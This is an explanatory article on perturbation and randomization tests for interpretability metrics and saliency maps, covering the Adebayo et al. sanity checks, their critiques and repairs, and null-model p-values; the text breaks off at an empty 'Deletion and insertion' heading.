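# Perturbation Tests for Interpretability Metrics

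## What a perturbation test is

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn and how they get from an input to an output. Engineers choose how a network trains, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine the network's behaviour, and nobody can work out that behaviour just by looking at the numbers. So researchers build explanations, such as a heat map over a photograph, a sentence about what one part of a language model responds to, or a diagram of the components that carry out some task. Explanations can look convincing and still be wrong, so researchers also score them. A metric, or score, is a number that is meant to measure how good an explanation or an interpretability method is.

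A perturbation test checks an interpretability score by destroying something the score should depend on, repeating the analysis, and seeing whether the score falls. For instance, a score meant to reflect what a language model has learned should drop when random values replace the model's weights. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) found that some common scores were similar for trained and randomly weighted models. A score that stays about the same when it should have fallen is insensitive, and a high value is weak evidence of the property it is named after.

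Perturbation tests are based on the idea that passing a check is evidence for an explanation only if some explanations could fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) traces this idea to Hempel and Oppenheim, who in 1948 required that an explanation have empirical content and be open to testing.

### Activations, maps, probes and autoencoders

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

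An attribution map (also called a saliency map) scores how much each part of an input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence, matters to one prediction. Many methods compute it from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that such a map indicates which inputs matter but not how the network processes them.

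A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. High accuracy means that the information can be read from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the network uses it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each latent will respond to only one. They usually have a language model write a short description of what a latent responds to. The auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model, given only that description, predicts where the latent is active.

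### Model, method and metric

A published interpretability score depends on the model, the method that produces the explanation, and the metric that grades it, and any of them can be at fault. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) describe a chain of modelling, explaining and evaluating in which uncertainty passes from each step to the next. Labelled data can show whether a model's predictions are right, but explanations can't be checked this way because nobody knows the true explanation of a large network's prediction. The grade a metric gives an explanation therefore can't be verified either.

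Suppose an attribution map for a photograph of a dog highlights the grass and scores poorly on a metric. The network may rely on the grass, in which case the map is right and the model is at fault. The network may instead rely on the dog, in which case the attribution method produced a bad map. Or the map may be accurate and the metric worthless. Good scores are just as ambiguous, and more dangerous because people are less likely to look for a fault.

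Testing a method and testing a metric are therefore different experiments. Researchers test a method by changing the network, recomputing the explanation and checking whether it changed. To test a metric, they keep the network fixed, deliberately damage the explanation and check whether its score falls. A method can pass its test even if the metric used to rank it fails, and vice versa.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, ran a perturbation test on their own metric, which turns an explanation back into a predictor. One method they scored was SHAP, a widely used attribution method that credits each input feature (a patient's age, for example) with a share of each prediction. Averaging those shares over many cases gives a curve of effect against feature value. Selbæk and Hammer read each feature's effect off its curve, add the effects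 up, and measure how well the sum reproduces the model's output on fresh data. They score the match with R², where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score for always guessing the average. Then they shuffled the values along each curve, so that every effect kept its size but belonged to the wrong feature value. Averaged over 13 real datasets, the score for SHAP fell from 0.798 to −0.416, which is worse than guessing the average, as it should be for a ruined explanation.

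Two established metrics, complexity and sparseness, did badly on the same material. Both measure how far an explanation concentrates on a few features, and both ranked the intact explanation above the shuffled one less than 30% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Neither metric is strictly broken. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that concentration is not faithfulness, and that a concentrated explanation can be entirely wrong. The problem arises when these scores appear beside faithfulness scores in a benchmark and readers assume that a better score means a more faithful explanation. A perturbation test always assumes something about what a score should depend on, and someone who rejects that assumption can reasonably dismiss the test.

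Sometimes plain algebra is enough to show that a metric is insensitive. One tempting way to grade SHAP is to predict the model's output at a new point from the total attributions of nearby points, giving closer points more weight. But SHAP's attributions for a case always add up to the model's prediction for that case minus its average prediction. With weights that sum to one, the average cancels:

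average prediction + weighted mean of (prediction − average prediction) = weighted mean of predictions

The score depends only on the attribution totals, so, as Selbæk and Hammer note, a fabricated set of attributions with the same totals would get an identical score.

### What can be destroyed

Perturbation tests most often target the weights. In model randomization, the tester replaces some or all of a trained network's weights with random values, either all at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the top or bottom of the network. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists the procedure in its catalogue of evaluation methods and credits it to 2018 work by Adebayo and colleagues. If the explanation stays largely the same, it is probably generic and carries little information about how this particular model decides. A change shows that the explanation depends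 on the weights, but it may still be a bad explanation.

Label randomization shuffles or replaces the training labels before training, so that a network can fit them only by memorizing noise. The tester then compares explanations of this network with explanations of one trained on the correct labels. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of such evaluations, a strong explanation method should yield low similarity between the two sets of explanations. Label randomization can also test a probe. If the probe reaches high accuracy on arbitrary labels, some of its accuracy on real ones may come from its own capacity to memorize. The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes the result of at least one randomization test, on either weights or labels.

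One way to test a metric is to damage the explanation itself. The tester knows the right answer in advance, because an explanation with added noise is worse than the original. The damage can also be gradual. Selbæk and Hammer added increasing amounts of noise to the curves from four explanation methods, and their score fell steadily for all four. A steady fall is more informative than a single drop from intact to ruined.

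Finally, a test can remove or corrupt the evidence, which is either the input or the activations that an explanation is meant to describe. If a description scores just as well when its author had no access to the activations, the information came from somewhere else. A variant in DFKI's catalogue inserts a random activation vector at one layer, which interrupts the computation without changing any weights.

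Hedström and colleagues perturb only the inputs and the weights, because they can directly check the size of those disturbances. They count a perturbation as disruptive if it changes the class the network predicts and as minor if it doesn't. This is principled, but it can make a metric's score ambiguous. When noise scrambles the weights, the explanation method may produce a new map that is faithful to the scrambled network, and a high faithfulness score would then be correct. Damaging the explanation and leaving the network unchanged avoids this ambiguity.

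### What should not change, and what should score well

A metric should also have required invariances, which are changes that should leave its score the same, such as a new random seed or a paraphrase. Reacting to perturbations isn't enough, because a random number generator would react to every one on the list. Hedström and colleagues therefore apply minor perturbations as well as disruptive ones, and expect a metric's scores and rankings to stay about the same under the minor ones, such as noise of at most 0.001 on each pixel.

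Explanation methods also have required invariances. DFKI describes a test by Kindermans and colleagues in which the experimenter shifts all the inputs and adjusts the first layer's biases (constants the layer adds to its sums) to cancel the shift exactly. Everything the network computes from there on is unchanged, so if the explanation changes, it depends on something that makes no difference to the network.

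A metric that gives every explanation a low score is useless, even though it never gives a ruined explanation a high one. A positive control, which is a case known to be good that a sound metric must score near the top, would reveal this flaw. Such cases are hard to find for large networks because nobody knows the correct explanations. The intact explanations in Selbæk and Hammer's experiment come close, but we know only that they are better than their damaged copies.

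The last distinction, between chance and the floor, is probably the most important one for interpreting published scores. Chance is the score that guessing would get. The floor is the score the whole pipeline returns when the thing it is supposed to measure is absent. The floor can be far above chance because the rest of the pipeline can still raise the score.

Selbæk and Hammer tested whether the smoothing that SHAP's curves need could account for SHAP's score. They ran the model's own predictions through the same smoothing, without using any explanation, and refitted the size of each curve's contribution to get the best match. This negative control scored 0.781, while guessing the average still scored 0. With the same refitting, SHAP scored 0.823, and two other ways of drawing such curves scored 0.805 and 0.806. SHAP therefore beat the negative control by only 0.042, a statistically solid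 difference but much smaller than its 0.823 lead over guessing the average. LIME, another popular attribution method, scored 0.762 after refitting, which is below the negative control.

### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration of a pipeline detecting a signal where none exists comes from neuroscience. In the conference poster *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) reported putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations, and asking it to judge what emotion each person was feeling.

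The researchers compared the scanner signal during the photographs with the signal at rest, separately for each of 8,064 voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan. Sixteen voxels passed the threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. With that many tests, about eight voxels should pass from noise alone. Once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a very lenient threshold of 0.25.

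Statisticians already knew all of this, and the standard software included the corrections, but researchers didn't always use them. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 74% of 260 brain-imaging studies of the relevant type in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, 9 out of 42 posters had done so.

The fish served as a null model, a system that lacks the structure under study and goes through the same analysis for comparison. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, applied this idea to neural networks, with a randomly weighted network in place of the fish. They acknowledge that the parallel is imperfect. A standard statistical correction removes the salmon's apparent brain activity. The harder cases in AI are effects that are large relative to chance and would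 survive any such correction, but are not large relative to those in a randomized network. The mistake in these cases is to use chance as the baseline when a randomized network already scores well above it.

### A p-value from null models

The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is a Monte Carlo test, meaning one that estimates a probability by repeated random draws. The researcher applies a method to the trained network and records the score, then builds B null models, applies the same method to each and records those scores too. The p-value is

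p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed score) / (B + 1)

Suppose B is 100 and 3 of the null models match or beat the trained model. Then p = 4/101, or about 0.04, which is just below the conventional significance threshold of 0.05.

The added ones treat the observed score as one more draw. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to land at any rank among the B + 1 networks, and the formula gives the chance that it ranks at least as high as it did. The added ones also keep p above zero. Its smallest possible value is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.0099 for 100 null models and 0.048 for 20. The test is valid for any B, but with 20 null models, a single one that ties with the trained network raises p to 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

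The meaning of the p-value depends on the null models. Randomizing every weight tests whether training matters at all, which the paper calls a low bar. A researcher could instead randomize a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random, take a checkpoint from partway through training, or shuffle the labels. Each null tests something different, so researchers should report which one they used. Most of these take little compute, and several need no retraining.

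A high score on a null model also needs careful interpretation. Unlike the dead fish, a randomized network still passes on much of the information in its input, and a probe can legitimately pick that up, as the paper's own probing experiments illustrate. The relevant quantity is then how much the trained network adds beyond that.

The paper overstates its case when it says that no dead salmon can remain if the null models include full weight randomization. A test at the 0.05 level still allows a false positive rate of up to one in twenty. A researcher who runs it separately on every layer, or on thousands of latents, without correcting for the number of tests makes the same error that the salmon scan demonstrated. A gap between the trained network and the null models can also be highly significant but too small to matter, so researchers have to report its size next to the p-value.

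## Saliency maps after a model's weights or labels are randomized

The best-known perturbation test in interpretability compares a trained network's saliency maps with those of a randomized copy. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) because researchers often chose saliency methods by how good the pictures looked. This is risky because an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data, produces images that look much like some saliency maps. A viewer who expects a network to recognise a bird by its shape will take an outline of the bird as confirmation, wherever the outline came from.

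### The 2018 experiments

Most of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested start from the gradient of a class score S with respect to the input image x:

- The plain gradient uses ∂S/∂x as it stands.
- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, usually an all-zero image, to the input. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline.
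- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input.
- Guided Backprop computes the gradient backwards through the network, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU (a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero).
- Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, where each channel is a coarse grid of activations. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds the channels up and keeps the positive values.
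- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backprop map to get pixel-level detail.

The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The others were a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, each trained separately on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). On MNIST, the two small networks had test accuracies of 99.2% and 98.7%, so they had learned a lot that randomization could destroy.

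In cascading randomization, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights cumulatively from the top layer (nearest the output) to the bottom, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. In independent randomization, they randomized only one layer at a time to see which layers a map depended on. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

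They used several similarity measures to compare each new map with the original. Spearman rank correlation measures how closely the two maps agree in ranking pixels by value. They calculated it on both signed and absolute values, and this choice mattered a great deal. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the maps patch by patch in brightness, contrast and structure. The last measure summarises the edge directions in each region as a histogram of gradients and correlates the two maps' histograms. To find the score each measure gives unrelated maps, they compared gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients maps with Gaussian noise. Averaged over 50 ImageNet images, every score was within 0.005 of zero.

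The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as random weights replaced the learned ones. The Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change under cascading randomization on any of the networks or datasets, and they barely changed when a single layer was random. For an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age from a skeletal X-ray, the Guided Backprop map was almost indistinguishable from the map for the same architecture with completely random weights.

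Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The shape of a bird stayed visible in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the maps still resembled the originals by SSIM, the histogram measure and the rank correlation of absolute values. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the cascading randomization began. The evidence that Grad-CAM passes is also mixed, because its SSIM on Inception v3 was about as high as Guided Backprop's. The case for passing it rests on the other measures and on the visible change in its maps.

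Adebayo and colleagues published the similarity scores as curves. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, gives a table for a similar cascade. Its scores are mean Spearman correlations with the original map over 40 images from four apple classes.

| Layers with random weights (cumulative) | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.392 | 0.746 |
| + last feature block | 0.365 | 0.808 |
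| + blocks 14–17 | 0.291 | 0.321 |
| + blocks 10–13 | 0.145 | 0.234 |
| + blocks 6–9 | 0.178 | 0.202 |
| Whole network | 0.177 | 0.256 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because much of its map comes from low-level image structure rather than what the classifier learned. It also warns readers to discount SmoothGrad's good scores for locating diseased spots. Few applied papers connect randomization results to localization scores in this way.

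For label randomization, Adebayo and colleagues permuted the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained each network until it fitted more than 95% of them. The networks classified new images no better than guessing. Their saliency maps should differ from those of networks trained on the true labels. For example, the paper argues that if a saliency map for CT scans stayed the same after someone assigned the diagnoses at random, it could not have been explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

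The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop maps changed too, but they still showed positive relevance on most of the digit, and an analyst could easily have accepted them. In the gradient × input and Integrated Gradients maps, many signs flipped, but the digit remained plainly visible.

### Why weights should matter, and why edges survive

Adebayo and colleagues use a linear model to show what a gradient map ought to do. Take f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂) for every input, so new weights give a new explanation. SmoothGrad gives the same answer, since averaging a constant leaves it alone. Gradient × input gives (w₁x₁, w₂x₂), and so does Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. (The paper prints an extra factor of ½ for Integrated Gradients, which looks like a slip and doesn't affect the argument.)

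Suppose the image has one bright pixel and one black one, x = (10, 0), and the weights are (3, −2). The gradient map is (3, −2) and the gradient × input map is (30, 0). Changing the weights to (−1, 4) changes the gradient map to (−1, 4), which reverses the ranking of the two pixels. The gradient × input map becomes (−10, 0). The bright pixel still dominates and the black one is still zero, so a map of absolute values looks the same as before. Only the sign shows that the bright pixel now lowers the output. Adebayo and colleagues found the same effect when they multiplied real images by random numbers instead of gradients. The structure of the image dominated the product, especially for images that are mostly black, like MNIST digits.

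Guided Backprop doesn't multiply by the input, so it needs another explanation. The paper offers the beginnings of one, using a network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Each pixel affects nine filter positions, and its gradient is

∂l/∂x_ij = Σ_k Σ_l a_(i+k, j+l) · w_kl

where l on the left is the network's output, k and l in the sums run over −1, 0 and 1, w_kl is a filter weight, and a is 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. In a flat region of the image all nine positions see the same thing, so they are all on or all off, and every pixel there gets the same gradient. Across an edge some positions are on and others off, and the sum comes out differently. This happens with nearly any nine weights, so a random filter traces outlines much as a trained one does.

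That argument covers one layer, and it applies to the plain gradient as well as to Guided Backprop. In a deep network, however, randomizing the weights changes the plain gradient but not Guided Backprop. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie and others, who found that Guided Backprop seems to partly reconstruct its input. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) develops a similar idea. It argues that methods that filter out negative values during the backward pass average the weights of the active neurons, and that this average aligns with the input. Random weights in the high layers disturb neither the alignment nor the backward steps that follow, so the map changes little even though the network's decision changes completely. The theory also suggests that training has some effect on the maps, which highlight general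 input features in a random network and the edges of the target object in a trained one.

### Signs and multipliers

The first dispute concerned absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes the cascade if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Their objection is reasonable, because a positive attribution in Integrated Gradients means that the pixel raised the score, and taking absolute values discards that information. The original paper reported both versions, so the disagreement is mostly about which one matches how people use the maps. For someone who reads a heat map as showing which pixels the network used, the absolute version is the relevant one, and Integrated Gradients still fails.

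*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of the maps' resemblance to the originals comes from multiplying by the input. The usual, "global" form of Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between input and baseline as its last step, and the "local" form omits this step. On an Inception network under cascading randomization, the local maps looked random from the third layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was roughly half that of the global maps. The multiplier doesn't depend on the weights, so any similarity it adds is uninformative about the network. The difference between the two forms did not show up in Spearman correlation, which fell close to zero for both once the last layer was randomized.

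Kokhlikyan and colleagues then ran the cascade on text, using BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to label sentences as positive or negative. The median cosine similarity was near zero for both forms of Integrated Gradients, so a method that had appeared insensitive to randomization on images passed on text. Their explanation is that a word enters the network as a long vector of numbers with no visible structure, and the map sums the attributions over that vector into one number per word. Positive and negative terms cancel in the sum, and the multiplier's contribution largely disappears. The averages come from only ten sentences, and the rank correlations varied more between runs than they did for images. Still, the result shows that one can't assume a saliency method's test results on photographs will hold for language.

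Altering a method can also make it pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) uses the gradients of all the class scores instead of just the chosen one, and zeroes out pixels based on how they compare. With this "competition among labels", both gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass the tests. LRP starts from the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution. It is less clear whether the maps are any more faithful, and the paper says only that the change possibly improves them. It also calls for less disruptive tests, since random layers and corrupted labels both alter a network drastically.

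### Does the task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the images used in these tests. An MNIST picture contains a single digit on a black background. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a random network that responds to bright strokes could produce a map that highlights it too. The two maps would then match even if the saliency method had no flaw. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem because they often show one centred object.

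They state the objection in the language of causal inference. The task determines both the network that comes out of training and the images on which one tests it, so it confounds the effect of the network on the map. The standard remedy is to measure the effect separately for each task and then average:

effect for image x = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; M_t) is the map for x from a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and the last factor is the probability that an image like x belongs to task t. The 2018 test is the special case in which every task is natural. Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason to use only natural tasks, and designed tasks that require a trained network to rely on a part of the image that a random network would not be expected to weight more heavily than the rest.

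One experiment deleted the bottom half of a randomly chosen half of the MNIST digits and trained a network to identify the damaged images. For an undamaged digit, this network's Guided Backprop map differed clearly from a random network's map. Another experiment added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to classify the added shape and another to classify the digit, both to 99% test accuracy. Each network's maps highlighted the object that determined its label.

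The most persuasive task used pairs of small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one picture in each pair determined the label, and a ResNet18 fine-tuned on the task reached about 77% test accuracy. Its maps focused on the espresso, while maps from a ResNet18 with random weights and from a pretrained one without the fine-tuning highlighted both pictures. Plain and guided backpropagation both showed this pattern, so both pass.

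These results refute the strong claim that Guided Backprop is just an edge detector. They don't show that its maps for ordinary classifiers reflect the weights, and Yona and Greenfeld accept that on standard MNIST the difference is about zero. Their evidence also consists of example maps judged by eye, a practice the 2018 paper warned against. The revised criterion is very permissive, since a method passes if at least one task produces a difference, and a tester who can invent tasks will rarely see a failure. Yona and Greenfeld similarly conclude that a carefully run test may be too weak to separate the methods people use.

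### Noise, and what randomization leaves intact

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided Backprop and LRP do poorly on tests that randomize the network, but they clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on tests that blur the highlighted regions and measure how the prediction changes. At least one kind of test therefore had to be a misleading measure of a method's quality.

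Part of the trouble lies in SSIM. For two patches A and B, one factor of its formula is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a constant. Identical patches give 1. With zero covariance the numerator shrinks to C₂ and the ratio is close to zero, which is the best possible result on a randomization test. Noise has zero covariance with everything, so a "method" that ignored the network and printed random pixels would come out on top. This matters in practice because the gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise. When a gradient map changes, SSIM can't separate the effect of the new weights from the effect of the noise.

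Recomputing the map on the unchanged network would expose a method that outputs random maps, because the map would change even though the weights had not. The plain gradient would pass this check. Its noise is a fixed function of the weights and the input, so for a given input it stays the same until the weights change, and then it changes across the whole map.

Randomizing layers from the top down also destroys less than it seems to. A partly randomized network has the form f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower part and g is the randomized upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel, whatever g is, so a faithful map must give it a score near zero both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16, an image classifier, intact up to layer 12 and randomized the rest with five different seeds. In the LRP maps, a lake surface and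 a lawn stayed irrelevant throughout, while the outline of a fish and a golf ball kept their relevance.

Strong activations tend to stay influential too. Suppose every activation in one group is at least K times as large as every activation in another, and a random layer gives each a normally distributed weight with mean zero. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the small group's total exceeds it is at most P(Z ≥ K), where Z follows a Cauchy distribution with scale √(n_small / n_large). For K = 5, this bound is about 6% when the groups are equal in size and about 35% when the small activations outnumber the large ones a hundred to one.

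Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more of the signal because skip connections copy activations past each group of layers, so part of the signal bypasses the randomized weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct because the network's output had barely changed either.

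In the *FedXCrop* table, SmoothGrad's correlation of 0.75 after only the classifier was randomized may partly reflect feature layers that still filtered out the same background. The lower rows are better evidence. In those rows, SmoothGrad's correlation drops to between 0.20 and 0.32, not far above Grad-CAM's.

Binder and colleagues agree that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they object to treating the amount of change as a measure of quality. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has any effect. Their arguments about preserved features depend on intact lower layers or skip connections, so they don't apply to a map that stays the same after all the weights are randomized in a network without skip connections.

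### The repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two new versions of the weight test in response. Smooth MPRT (the letters stand for Model Parameter Randomisation Test) tries to remove the advantage of noisy maps:

1. Make N copies of the image, each with a little random noise. The paper recommends N = 50, since results changed little beyond that.
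2. Compute a map for each copy on the trained network, and average the maps.
3. Randomize the network from the bottom layer upwards, and average the maps of the noisy copies in the same way after each step.
4. Scale each averaged map by its root mean square, which is steadier than scaling by the largest and smallest pixel, and compare the two with SSIM.

Averaging considerably raised the SSIM between gradient-based methods' maps before and after randomization, but hardly changed it for Guided Backprop. The largest gap between any two methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise had therefore made the gradient methods look better on the test, but most of the gap remained without it. The procedure amounts to applying SmoothGrad to every method before evaluating it, so it removes any noise that users would see in practice.

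Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure altogether:

1. Compute the map on the trained network, sort its pixel values into 100 bins, and calculate the entropy ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of pixels in bin i.
2. Randomize every weight and calculate the entropy of the new map.
3. Report the relative increase, (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

A saliency map's entropy is low when a few pixels are strong and most are near zero, and it rises as the values spread over more bins. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. The reasoning is that a random network's output carries less information, so a faithful map of it should look more disordered.

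This version ranked Guided Backprop above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing one of the best-known findings of 2018. Hedström and colleagues also included purely random maps as a control. These scored lower than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings they still ranked above LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. No method consistently ranked first across the networks and datasets.

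The entropy score ignores where pixels are, because it is computed from a histogram of their values. If randomization moved a highlight from the dog to the grass without changing its brightness, the score would be zero, even though the explanation had changed completely. A map that stayed on the dog but became slightly blurrier could still earn a good score. Efficient MPRT therefore measures something narrower than dependence on the weights, and its new ranking is a weak reason to prefer Guided Backprop.

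The experiment on layer order is more convincing. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance once Hedström and colleagues had randomized one layer, whether they started at the top or the bottom of the network. But the maps changed faster when randomization ran from the bottom up. Guided Backprop and one variant of LRP looked almost unchanged in the top-down cascade but changed noticeably in the bottom-up one. All the methods changed to some degree, so all of them pass if any change counts as a pass. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 report of no change in Guided Backprop. Differences in network, scaling and layer order probably all contribute to the discrepancy.

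Hedström and colleagues compared the three tests using the minor and disruptive perturbations from their group's 2023 paper. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of explanation methods, the entropy version scored highest in nine, the smoothed version in seven and the original test in none. But the highest score was 0.740 out of a possible 1, and several of the winning margins were smaller than the variation between runs.

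### Object detectors and transformers

An object detector predicts each object's location as well as its class, so each edge of the bounding box needs an explanation too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested Guided Backprop, Integrated Gradients and smoothed versions of both on three detectors. They graded the maps produced after randomization by eye, with a maximum score of 7, on six features, such as whether the map still traced edges or still covered only the object being explained.

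EfficientDet-D0, the newest detector, scored 7 with all four methods, and SSD scored 5 with all four. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with both forms of Integrated Gradients but only 1 with both forms of Guided Backprop. Its randomized maps showed a checkerboard pattern that kept SSIM high even as it shifted across the image. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on 15 images and subjective grades. The Guided Backprop comparison with EfficientDet-D0 is also less informative than it looks, because that detector has no ReLUs and Guided Backprop therefore reduces to the plain gradient.

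They also trained an SSD detector on sonar images of marine debris with random class labels and noisy box positions. Every method's maps changed, though for some objects only in intensity and texture. The paper is inconsistent about the weight test. In the results section, every method passes because its maps always changed in some way, but in the conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. The two sections disagree because the test has never had a threshold for how much change is enough.

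Attention is the obvious candidate for a saliency map in transformers. Its weights determine how much each word or image patch draws on the others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that quite different attention patterns can produce nearly identical predictions, so attention alone doesn't determine a unique explanation. A common alternative, attention rollout, averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix and multiplies the results across layers.

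*qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on a vision transformer with a built-in explanation map, shows that cosine similarity can be misleading in this test. After full weight randomization, the built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which by itself looks like a failure. But the two maps' patch rankings were negatively correlated, and their top tenths of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. A gradient-based variant of rollout also kept a cosine similarity near 1 while its ranking of the patches deteriorated.

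Cosine similarity can be high even between unrelated maps. If two such maps have no negative values and share the same mean m and standard deviation s, their expected cosine is roughly m² / (m² + s²), which is 0.96 when s is a fifth of m. Unrelated smooth, non-negative maps can therefore score almost as high as identical ones, so the near-zero floor that Adebayo and colleagues measured for other quantities doesn't apply to cosine similarity.

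*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a better result for HiT, a transformer that limits mixing between image patches to keep each patch's contribution separate. Under the cascade, both the rank correlation and the ordinary correlation of its maps fell below 0.5 and stayed there. This design lowers accuracy. The larger HiT model scored 75.0% on ImageNet, compared with 83.6% for a conventional transformer of similar size.

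New saliency methods still fail this test, sometimes completely. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) splits a network into two streams with non-negative weights and derives three saliency methods from the split. After randomization, the maps from one of these methods, SplitLRP, had a signed rank correlation of about 1.00 and a histogram similarity of about 0.99 with the original maps. The paper notes that SplitLRP reduces to a scaled version of gradient × input on the split network. The non-negative weights probably make the maps even less sensitive to randomization, because they prevent the sign flips that change ordinary gradient × input maps.

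*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) examines where the information gets lost. It treats the backward computation of a map as a distribution over paths from the output to the input, and measures the distance between two networks' distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for no shared paths. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, LRP maps kept a rank correlation of 0.454 after full randomization, the highest of any method tested. But the path distance was already large after one layer was randomized, and soon levelled off near its value for a fully random network. So the computation had changed, but summing the paths into one number per pixel hid the change. This diagnosis is useful, but *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that the maps themselves, which are what people look at, still fail.

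### What a pass and a failure establish

A saliency method fails most clearly when its map stays the same, signs included, after every weight is randomized, as SplitLRP's does. Such a map is no use for finding bugs or learned biases, though Adebayo and colleagues allow that it might still describe the architecture. Other failures support weaker conclusions. If the maps resemble each other only in absolute value, their signs may still carry information about the network. If only the top layers were randomized, a faithful map might also have changed little. And if each image contains a single object on a plain background, the random network may itself respond mainly to the object, so a faithful map could highlight it too.

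Passing the weight-randomization test shows that the weights have some effect on the map, but very little else. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* goes too far when it infers from low similarity between the maps before and after randomization that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Measured by SSIM, random noise passes the test better than any real method, so a method isn't more faithful just because its maps change more.

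Showing that a saliency map is right requires cases where the correct answer is known. Yona and Greenfeld's picture pairs are a modest example, because the label depended on one picture and the fine-tuned network had learned to use that picture, at least most of the time. The pairs work as a positive control for saliency methods. A method that marked the baboon when the label was "espresso" would have failed, however sensitive it was to random weights.

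## Scores that grade attribution maps

Tasks with a known right answer, like the picture pairs, are rare, so researchers usually rank attribution methods by a score. Most of these scores assume that removing the pixels that matter to a prediction will change it more than removing other pixels.

### Deletion and insertion

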